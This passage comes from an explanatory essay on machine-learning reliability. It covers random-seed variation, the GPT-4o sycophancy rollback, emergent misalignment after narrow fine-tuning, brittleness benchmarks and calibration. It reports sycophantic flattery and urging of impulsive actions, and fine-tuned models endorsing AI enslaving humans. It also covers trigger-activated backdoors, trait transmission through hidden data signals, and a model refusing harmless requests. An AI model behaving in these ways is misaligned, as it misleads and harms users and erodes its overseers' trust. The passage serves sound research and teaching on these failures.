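| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on degraded ones. But every copy lost more than 50 points on pixelated images, so most of the drop was common to all of them and the seed affected only its size.

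Average accuracy also doesn't show how often models disagree about individual images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16 percent of the ordinary photographs, even though their scores were nearly identical. They disagreed on 51 percent of the ObjectNet images.

In a medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from four types of camera. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a fifth type than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to explain the whole difference (p = 0.007). Two copies had predicted probabilities that matched actual disease rates about equally well on each of the four familiar cameras, but not on the fifth. A clinic that bought new cameras could therefore get good or bad risk estimates depending on a random seed the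 developers had never considered.

The evidence from ten copies of a skin-condition model was weaker. Accuracy varied more than expected across the copies for one skin type (p = 0.03), but the variation for three others was consistent with chance. D'Amour and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

The researchers also studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors order blood tests at particular times for practical reasons, and a model can learn from that timing as well as from the results. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests irrelevant to the diagnosis, performance fell more in some copies of the model than in others. Even between two networks that differed only in their random seed, the decisions that changed were mostly for different patients or times.

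One hundred copies of a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to were all between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate, but the strength of their gender stereotypes varied much more. The correlation between a model's gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate models did not have noticeably stronger associations.

The problem is probably larger than these experiments show, because a seed is only one of the arbitrary choices in a pipeline. Others include how fast to adjust the parameters and how many examples to process at a time.

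### Training models to be different

Copies with different seeds may still all find the same shortcut. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, therefore trained several models together and penalised them for being alike. For each image, they calculated how the output of each model would respond to a small change in every pixel. This list of responses is the gradient, written ∇. The penalty for two models is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

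$$L_{\text{indep}} = \cos^2\left(\nabla_x f_1(x), \nabla_x f_2(x)\right)$$

The measure is zero when the models respond to unrelated changes in the image and one when they respond to the same change. A further penalty discourages differences that would never show up on natural photographs, such as sensitivity to a single stray pixel. Without this penalty, two models could satisfy the formula and still give the same answer to every real image.

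In a task of answering questions about photographs, the method produced three models that gave the same answers to most training and test questions but relied on different parts of the picture. Agreement between models therefore offers only limited reassurance. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate form of the problem, in which equally accurate models reach the same answer from different evidence.

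Some of the models that Teney and colleagues trained did better than an ordinarily trained model on data that differed from the training data. But selecting those models required examples from the new setting or knowledge of the task. Teney and colleagues conclude that scores on familiar data are not enough to identify the model that will do best elsewhere without a further assumption.

### Seeds in speech and language models

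Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, ran a similar experiment on a language model that transcribes speech. They fine-tuned it six times on 460 hours of clear recorded English. Each run started from the same parameter values, so the seed mainly affected the order of the examples and which parts of the network the program randomly switched off during training.

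The six speech recognition models, trained with different random seeds, had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings from the same source as their training data. On Common Voice, a different dataset, their error rates differed by as much as 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the held-out recordings did worst. For Black speakers in another dataset, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual margin of error for a single model, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. A company that tested one model for fairness could therefore report a precise error rate and get a very different one after retraining.

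The seed mattered less when Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied speech, although its effect did not disappear. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 runs of training language models from scratch, across five model sizes, and finds that training is highly consistent, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) finds that the predictions of larger models with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while those of the smallest models never did. Predictions agreed less on rare words than on common ones. More data and larger models therefore seem to reduce the influence of chance, but they reduce it least where examples are scarce.

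### Training on an imperfect proxy

In an underspecified pipeline, the training goal leaves some behaviour undetermined. A different problem arises when the goal itself is slightly wrong. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful conversation, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually accompanies what they want. Training then increases any behaviour that raises the proxy, even if it isn't helpful.

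Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training program makes highly rated answers more likely. Several signals contribute to the rating. In the simplest version, the total reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall, at 7.4 to 6.6. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.5 to 6.5. The quality and approval scores are the same, but training now pushes the model towards flattery.

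Something like this happened when OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

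The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of each change.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations, which cover abilities such as mathematics, coding and conversation, generally looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published rules for its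 models discouraged it.

OpenAI released the update because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattering answers, such a trial will favour the fault that the reward introduced. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's preferences develop over time.

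OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for flattery to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce even small updates. These steps address the missing measurement more directly than they address the proxy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery affected the whole industry and that fully removing it would require larger changes to how companies train models.

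### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported one such effect in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

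But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user tired of their husband consider hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what the developers intended. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

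Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user explicitly asked for flawed examples, for instance for teaching. The code alone therefore cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model's broader behaviour depends on the intention the examples imply, since someone who silently supplies dangerous code appears to mean harm.

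A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on programming would miss all of this, and even a broader test could miss it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 6 percent of answers were misaligned on a larger set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as computer code raised the rate, including in models that had seemed unaffected. They also produced models that misbehaved only when the request contained a trigger, such as a specific word.

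### How general is the effect?

Other researchers have found misalignment after training on other kinds of data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes models that became misaligned after training on number sequences from a misaligned model. The researchers had already removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and reading the remaining sequences would not have revealed the danger.

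Many models do not show this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Compared with copies trained on secure code, only two models became more misaligned with both seeds, and another three did with one. The two models affected with both seeds were among the largest, each with more than 200 billion parameters.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to discrimination. If a model showed a behaviour at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, they calculated the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

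$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20 to 60 percent, for example, gives a Δ of 0.5. The average Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Qwen's average may be low because the model's unusual design made the fine-tuning method largely ineffective. Ministral lost some of its general ability, which could account for part of its score.

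Domingues and colleagues also put the original eight questions to all the fine-tuned models. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but increased discrimination by 0.18 on the Δ scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The questions were a fairly good guide to the overall amount of change but did not reliably show which behaviours had changed.

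### Why does narrow training spread?

The explanation with the most direct experimental support is that narrow training strengthens internal patterns associated with malicious characters, which language models already contain and could have learned from ordinary text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies such a pattern in a model before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the misaligned share from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to a model without any fine-tuning raised the share to as much as 45.4 percent. Because these results come from manipulating the pattern directly, they are stronger evidence than a correlation. This account is compatible with the one about implied intentions, because silently harmful examples may be what strengthens the malicious pattern.

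Schreiber and Goldstein instead blame excessive training. In one run, a model had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the task performance in five of the seven affected runs. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would be enough, because in their experiments a model's coding was still improving when misalignment appeared. The two groups disagree partly about how much task performance a developer should give up.

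Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it was highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little further training could make a misaligned model behave well again. Most of that apparent recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet say which is right. It may still be possible to predict misalignment without knowing this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity in response to a question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

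### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Developers often test small models to estimate what larger, more expensive ones will do. This works only if abilities change predictably with size. In 2022 Jason Wei and collaborators described "emergent" abilities, on which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, beyond which performance rises sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. If such jumps are real, tests of small models could miss them.

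Rylan Schaeffer and collaborators replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is correct. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the share of correct numbers rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 percent. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the accuracy on each digit has improved steadily. Zhao recommends replacing pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones before calling any ability emergent.

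*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) sets out two main replies from supporters of emergence. The first is that a smooth curve can still cross an important threshold, such as the point where a model begins to do better than guessing. A user who needs a complete ten-digit number gets no benefit from nine correct digits. The second is to define emergence by a model's loss during its initial training instead of by its size. An ability is then emergent if models lack it until their loss falls below a certain level.

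Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, connect the dispute to random seeds. Using hundreds of seeds, they trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with network size. But a researcher who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden jump, because one network happened to be in the unsuccessful group and the next largest in the successful one.

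Zhao, Qin and colleagues still saw the two groups when they used a continuous measure of error, so pass-or-fail scoring was not the only cause of the split. They found a similar split in a small language model after randomly resetting its last layer 80 times and retraining it each time on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. Some copies never learned to answer in the required format, while a model three times as large learned it every time. The researchers did not have the resources to retrain large language models from scratch, so how often such splits occur at the largest scales remains uncertain.

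The scoring argument therefore explains some jumps but not all of them. Recent work has turned to predicting performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple curve when researchers control the training conditions. Performance is harder to predict when conditions are less uniform. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that performance on a given task usually did not follow a predictable curve, even when the training and validation data stayed the same. Some tasks improved suddenly, some showed no trend, and others got worse before they got better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that carefully chosen measures make prediction easier but not reliable.

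Even when an ability improves smoothly, the trend helps developers anticipate it only if someone is measuring it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use "emergent" for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Such an ability could improve steadily through several generations of models and still surprise their developers.

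## Are larger models less brittle?

A system is brittle if a change that should matter little or not at all, such as a misspelled word in a question, greatly alters its performance. Larger language models usually lose less accuracy when the wording changes, but their remaining failures are hard to find in advance. This partly supports the common expectation among developers that brittleness will fade as models grow and train on more varied text.

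### The case for scale

The main argument that larger models are less brittle is that their training data covers more kinds of input. If models fail on kinds of input that are missing from their training data, broader data should reduce those failures. Developers pretrain language models on web text, which contains misspellings, dialects and many ways of asking the same question. An input that would be a distribution shift for a system trained on narrower data may therefore be familiar to these models.

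A larger model may also make better use of what it has seen. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) proves a result for a simplified, linear model that works out its task from examples in the prompt. The largest shift it can withstand, ρ, grows with the square root of its capacity, *m*:

$$\rho_{\max} \propto \sqrt{m}$$

Doubling the shift a model can tolerate takes four times the capacity. Experiments on 21 real language models broadly followed the predicted trend, with diminishing returns in very deep networks.

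Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports how models perform when the same text is split into unusual tokens. On mathematics problems in several languages, this lowered the score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 21.1 percent and that of a 14-billion-parameter model by 16.2 percent. The larger model was more robust, even though the two scored almost the same on normally split text.

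*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) finds that larger models' answers generally changed less when researchers moved the worked examples within the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, however, the move changed more than 90 percent of predictions for nearly every model, large or small.

Some older large models were extremely brittle. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. In tests with images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) finds that a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL was less sensitive to prompt format than a smaller one, but a larger version of Gemma-3 was more sensitive.

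### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison at Meta in *Brittlebench*, altering questions from existing benchmarks in ways that should not affect the correct answer. Some changes damaged the wording with typos, missing small words or extra spaces. Others paraphrased the question, padded it with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, or added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase. An AI judge checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest changes and found only five that had lost crucial information.

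A benchmark normally asks each question in one form. Romanou and colleagues asked it in many and recorded whether each answer was right (*Y* = 1) or wrong (*Y* = 0). They then split the variance of the results into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\right) + \mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\right]$$

Here *D* is the question and *P* is the form of the prompt. The first part measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The second measures how often the result for a single question changes with the prompt.

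If a model that is right half the time always answers the same half of the questions correctly, all the variance comes from question difficulty. Another model might answer every question correctly, but only for half of the versions of its prompt, so that all the variance comes from the prompt. An ordinary test could score both models at about 50 percent, although users would have very different experiences with them.

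The prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they could not separate the prompt's effect from chance variation between runs. Harsher changes would also have raised the shares.

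The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost to the most damaging change of each type, across six multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column is the average of the other four.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
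| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Larger models lost fewer points on average. Llama 3.1 lost half as many with 70 billion parameters as with 8 billion, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost fewer than either. But more than nine-tenths of the difference between the smallest Llama and Opus comes from padding and added context. Damaged words lowered every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points, and the margins of error are wide enough that these differences between models may be noise.

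Inserting runs of spaces hurt Opus the most, lowering its score by 6.5 points. Typos lowered it by 4.3 points, but the test gave each word a 50 percent chance of an error, so ordinary careless typing would probably have a smaller effect.

Size also only partly explains the averages. Llama 3.3 70B has as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B but lost less accuracy, which suggests that the later training helped. In the Qwen family, the 8B model lost more than the 4B model. Adding quotation marks cut the 8B model's accuracy from 78.5 to 62.0 percent and the 4B model's from 75.7 to 68.5 percent.

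Such reversals were common. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each task before and after each change, and the order differed in 63 percent of cases. A case counted even if only two nearly equal models traded places, and most changes left the overall order similar, with rank correlations above 0.8. Quotation marks and blank lines changed the order more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

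Multiple-choice tests cannot reveal some of these failures. When Romanou and colleagues damaged words in requests for short computer programs, Qwen 3 32B's success rate fell from 37.2 to 0.9 percent. The model copied the damaged words into its code, which then would not run even where the logic was right.

### Typos and reasoning

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results probably understate what it could do. Both commercial models are from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. But more reasoning may not help much with damaged text. When Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy rose, but the harmful changes still lowered it by 2.4 points on average, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning.

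Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that reasoning could make typos more harmful. When they replaced one letter in each of 10 percent of the words with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard, GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 with it on, although its accuracy on clean text was about 91 percent in both settings. Size did help when they swapped adjacent letters, as Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 points on GSM8K while a model with 70 billion parameters lost 13.

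Zhu and colleagues trace the loss of accuracy to the way a misspelling can break a familiar word into rare tokens. At each step, a language model calculates how much weight, called attention, to give each token, and these rare tokens drew a disproportionate share. Adding fillers such as "um" also lengthened the prompt but barely affected accuracy, so length alone did not explain the loss. Accuracy fell most in mathematics, because a damaged quantity often cannot be recovered from the rest of the question.

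To test this explanation, the researchers restored parts of the calculation by hand in four smaller models. Restoring the original attention while leaving the fragments in place made three models worse. Restoring both the attention and the original tokens recovered between 45 and 71 percent of the lost accuracy in three models, but did not clearly help the fourth. Spell-checking the text or asking a model to repair it did not consistently restore the lost accuracy, so developers cannot assume that a simple filter will fix the problem.

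### When the users change

Artificial typos may not resemble the changes a system encounters in practice. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied natural changes with a method they call LENS. They used WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024.

Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on requests from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on requests from another. They compared each model's answers with those of a model whose training included requests from the same source as the test, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. To compare the requests, they used a similarity score called MAUVE, which averaged 0.96 for random samples from the whole collection.

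| What changed | Similarity of requests | Lost to the matched rival | Beat the matched rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The models lost 73 percent of contests on average, but this does not measure a fall in accuracy, because a losing answer might still have been acceptable. The similarity score was also a poor predictor of losses across the three kinds of change. Requests from different user groups were more alike than those from different periods, yet the models lost twice as often in the user group test. A likely reason is that the rivals in the time test shared their earlier training months with the models they beat, while those in the other tests had separate data.

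The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. This is evidence that brittleness does not fall quickly as models grow, but both models are small by current standards. The study applies most directly to companies that fine-tune a small model on data from their existing customers and then attract different kinds of customers. It cannot show whether a large general-purpose model would have the same weakness.

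### Changed numbers and changed facts

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026), Barker, Lakha and colleagues replaced the numbers in arithmetic problems but kept the solution steps the same. They tested three open models with between 31 and 120 billion parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 12 to 26 points. Some decline would have occurred by chance, because the researchers started from problems that a model had already answered correctly, and a model that got lucky once may not do so again. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, most results stayed near or above 98 percent.

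This contrast suggests that brittleness appears near the limit of a model's ability. *FormInv* (2026) finds a similar pattern in university-level and more advanced mathematics. Rewording affected all nine models more on hard theorems than on easier ones, and two models built for reasoning were the most stable on the hard theorems. If this pattern is general, a better model will be steady on today's tasks but still brittle on the harder ones people then give it.

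A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the facts change. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave 12 models dilemmas with a safe choice, then added a fact that made that choice harmful. For example, waiting before stopping a computer process may be safe, but not if the process is encrypting a company's files. In dilemmas about scarce resources, every model chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time before the update. Afterwards, they kept the now harmful choice in 14 to 90 percent of the cases they had first got right.

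Within the Llama family, the larger model did better, but size was a poor guide to performance overall. Across all the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 8B kept the harmful choice 78 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 38 percent. Qwen3-32B did so only 16 percent of the time, less than any of the four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 44 percent. The models rarely failed because they couldn't predict the consequences. When Choi and Kwon asked three of the models what the harmful choice would lead to, the models predicted the harm correctly in 271 of 320 such cases.

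### Simple tasks and the models of late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models released since July 2026 on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam at the front of a picture. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts and gave each model six attempts at every prompt. From these attempts they estimated how often a model would be right on a single try and on 16 tries in a row, four for each prompt in a family.

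| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Each of the 18 models solved at least 98.5 percent of the families at least once in 16 tries, so they were usually able to solve a family but did not do so every time. Small error rates also compound over 16 tries, as they do over the digits of a long number. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99 percent of the time gets all 16 tries right only 85 percent of the time.

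These results again partly support the idea that larger models are less brittle, since the companies' small, fast models did much worse than their leading ones. However, Google's mid-range Neon scored higher than its flagship, Carbon, although their margins of error overlap. Opus 5.5 lost some points by refusing harmless requests, and its score would rise to 67.4 percent if refusals and other missing answers counted as correct.

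GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors were highly repeatable. It answered 97.9 percent of prompts correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5 percent correctly all four times, so one test of a prompt nearly always showed how the model would do on it again. But among the 12 best models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failure on similar prompts from the same family. One spatial problem had four versions, and reviewers had checked that all four required the same logic. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused only 11 errors in 324 attempts. A company that used a second provider's model to check the first would often have missed this error.

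The scores show that a newer generation can still fail on tasks of this kind, but they do not measure how often errors occur in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that had caused at least one earlier model to fail.

A newer model can also be worse at a particular task. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests models on problems about the forces in engineering structures. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.0 percent, while the older Claude Opus 5 solved 91.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0 percent. When Fable 5.1 got a problem wrong, it had usually stopped reasoning long before its limit and given a complete answer. It may have reasoned too little about problems that looked routine.

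### Why hard problems are a poor guide to easy ones

Kelly and colleagues contrast these errors with mathematical results from the same autumn. In September 2026, OpenAI announced computer-checked, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November. Anyone would trust a person capable of such work to count mugs.

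That trust relies on the fact that human skills tend to build on one another. Someone who can do advanced mathematics can almost always do the simpler things too. The order of difficulty is different for language models. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of simple task. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. The researchers had chosen tasks that exposed models' weaknesses, so the correlation may not hold for tasks in general, but it shows that how hard a task is for people is an unsafe guide to how hard it is for a model.

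Researchers can let a model attempt a mathematical proof many times and keep a version that a proof checker accepts, so the result shows what the model can do at its best. A hospital or an accounts department usually gets one answer to each question, often without an automatic way to check it, so it depends on how well the model performs every time.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) uses experiments on small networks to offer one explanation for the unevenness. The researchers trained a network on a task that depended on a simpler skill. The network learned the parts of that skill that the task used, while other parts became harder to detect inside it. It performed almost perfectly on ordinary inputs but failed on some that the researchers constructed. By the same logic, a large model could master a difficult task without fully acquiring the simpler skills people would assume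 it needed. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in large models, and the study found that it explains only part of the failures even in small ones.

Uneven ability matters most when users cannot tell which tasks a system does reliably. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system's value depends on whether users can tell this, as well as on its average quality. It cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. Higher average quality could make this problem worse if it leads people to check fewer answers.

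### What would settle the question

Current evidence supports the claim that scale reduces average loss, but this does not justify relying on a large model for a task merely because the task seems easy. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether failures are disappearing or shifting to other tasks, which researchers could test.

One way to test whether larger models are less brittle is to measure how hard new failures are to find. The prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* came from failures of models available in the first half of 2026. Researchers could write new, equally simple prompts aimed at GPT-6.2 Astra and count how many they had to try for each failure. If that number rises steeply with each generation, brittleness is disappearing, but if it stays level, training has fixed the known cases and left others like them.

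A second test would separate the effect of model size from that of training. Developers could train models of several sizes on the same data, then apply the Brittlebench prompt changes over repeated runs so that chance variation is not mistaken for sensitivity to the prompt. If scale reduces brittleness, even the most damaging type of change should do less harm as the models grow. Repeating LENS with much larger models would show whether broad pretraining removes the advantage of having seen a particular group of users before.

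Which problems a model gets wrong matters as well as how many. Kelly and colleagues found that 73 percent of wrong answers involved misreading an image, and partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. If future models' failures fall into groups like these, developers can warn users about them. But if a model still solves three versions of a problem and fails on the fourth, users still won't know which answers to check, even if fewer are wrong.

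## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

If a system flagged its doubtful answers, users would know which ones to check. Several methods make this possible for cases similar to those developers used to set them up. All of these methods work less well under distribution shift, when new cases differ from those earlier ones, and errors also tend to become more common.

### Visible and silent failures

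Suppose the X-ray tool fails on 50 of every 1,000 images. If it shows an error message each time, a radiologist reads those 50 images without its help and the hospital loses a little time. If it labels all 50 "not suspicious", the labels look just like correct ones, so the hospital would have to check every image with that label to find the mistakes. Software that acts on a model's output has the same problem. It can stop or alert someone when an answer is missing, but it treats a wrong answer in the usual format as it would a correct one.

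A change of setting can make failures less visible. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) studied eleven small models that find a person in a picture and draw a box around them, which a vehicle's planning software could use. The study deliberately caused failures in simulation, first on everyday photographs and then on street scenes taken from a moving vehicle. Sometimes a model drew no box, and sometimes it drew a normal-looking box in the wrong place or around the wrong thing. For six of the models, the table shows each kind of failure as a percentage of the pictures in which the model had found the person under a control condition.

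| Model | Everyday photos: no box | Everyday photos: wrong box | Street scenes: no box | Street scenes: wrong box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 56.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 30.8 |
| GDINO-Tiny | 49.4 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
| GDINO-Base | 29.9 | 25.0 | 1.4 | 38.9 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 53.4 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| YOLO11s | 72.8 | 5.5 | 81.5 | 4.6 |

On the street scenes, InternVL3-2B's total failure rate fell from 57.7 to 35.4 percent, but its rate of wrong boxes rose from almost zero to nearly a third. The planning software cannot distinguish wrong boxes from correct ones. Conventional detectors such as YOLO11s still failed mostly by drawing no box. They draw one only when a confidence score passes a threshold, whereas Qwen3-VL-2B writes the coordinates as ordinary text and produced a box every time.

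InternVL3-2B's street figures come from only 305 pictures because the model found so few of the people in street scenes, even under the control condition. Liang and colleagues caused the failures on purpose, so the percentages do not measure how often a vehicle would encounter them in normal driving. But the results show that a safety check designed around missing boxes could stop working when the scenery changes.

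### Calibration

A confidence figure attached to each answer helps users decide which ones to check, provided the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

When a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain, it should rain on 80 percent of those days. To check a model in the same way, developers group its answers on held-out cases by confidence and count how many in each group are correct. Here is an invented result for 1,000 X-rays.

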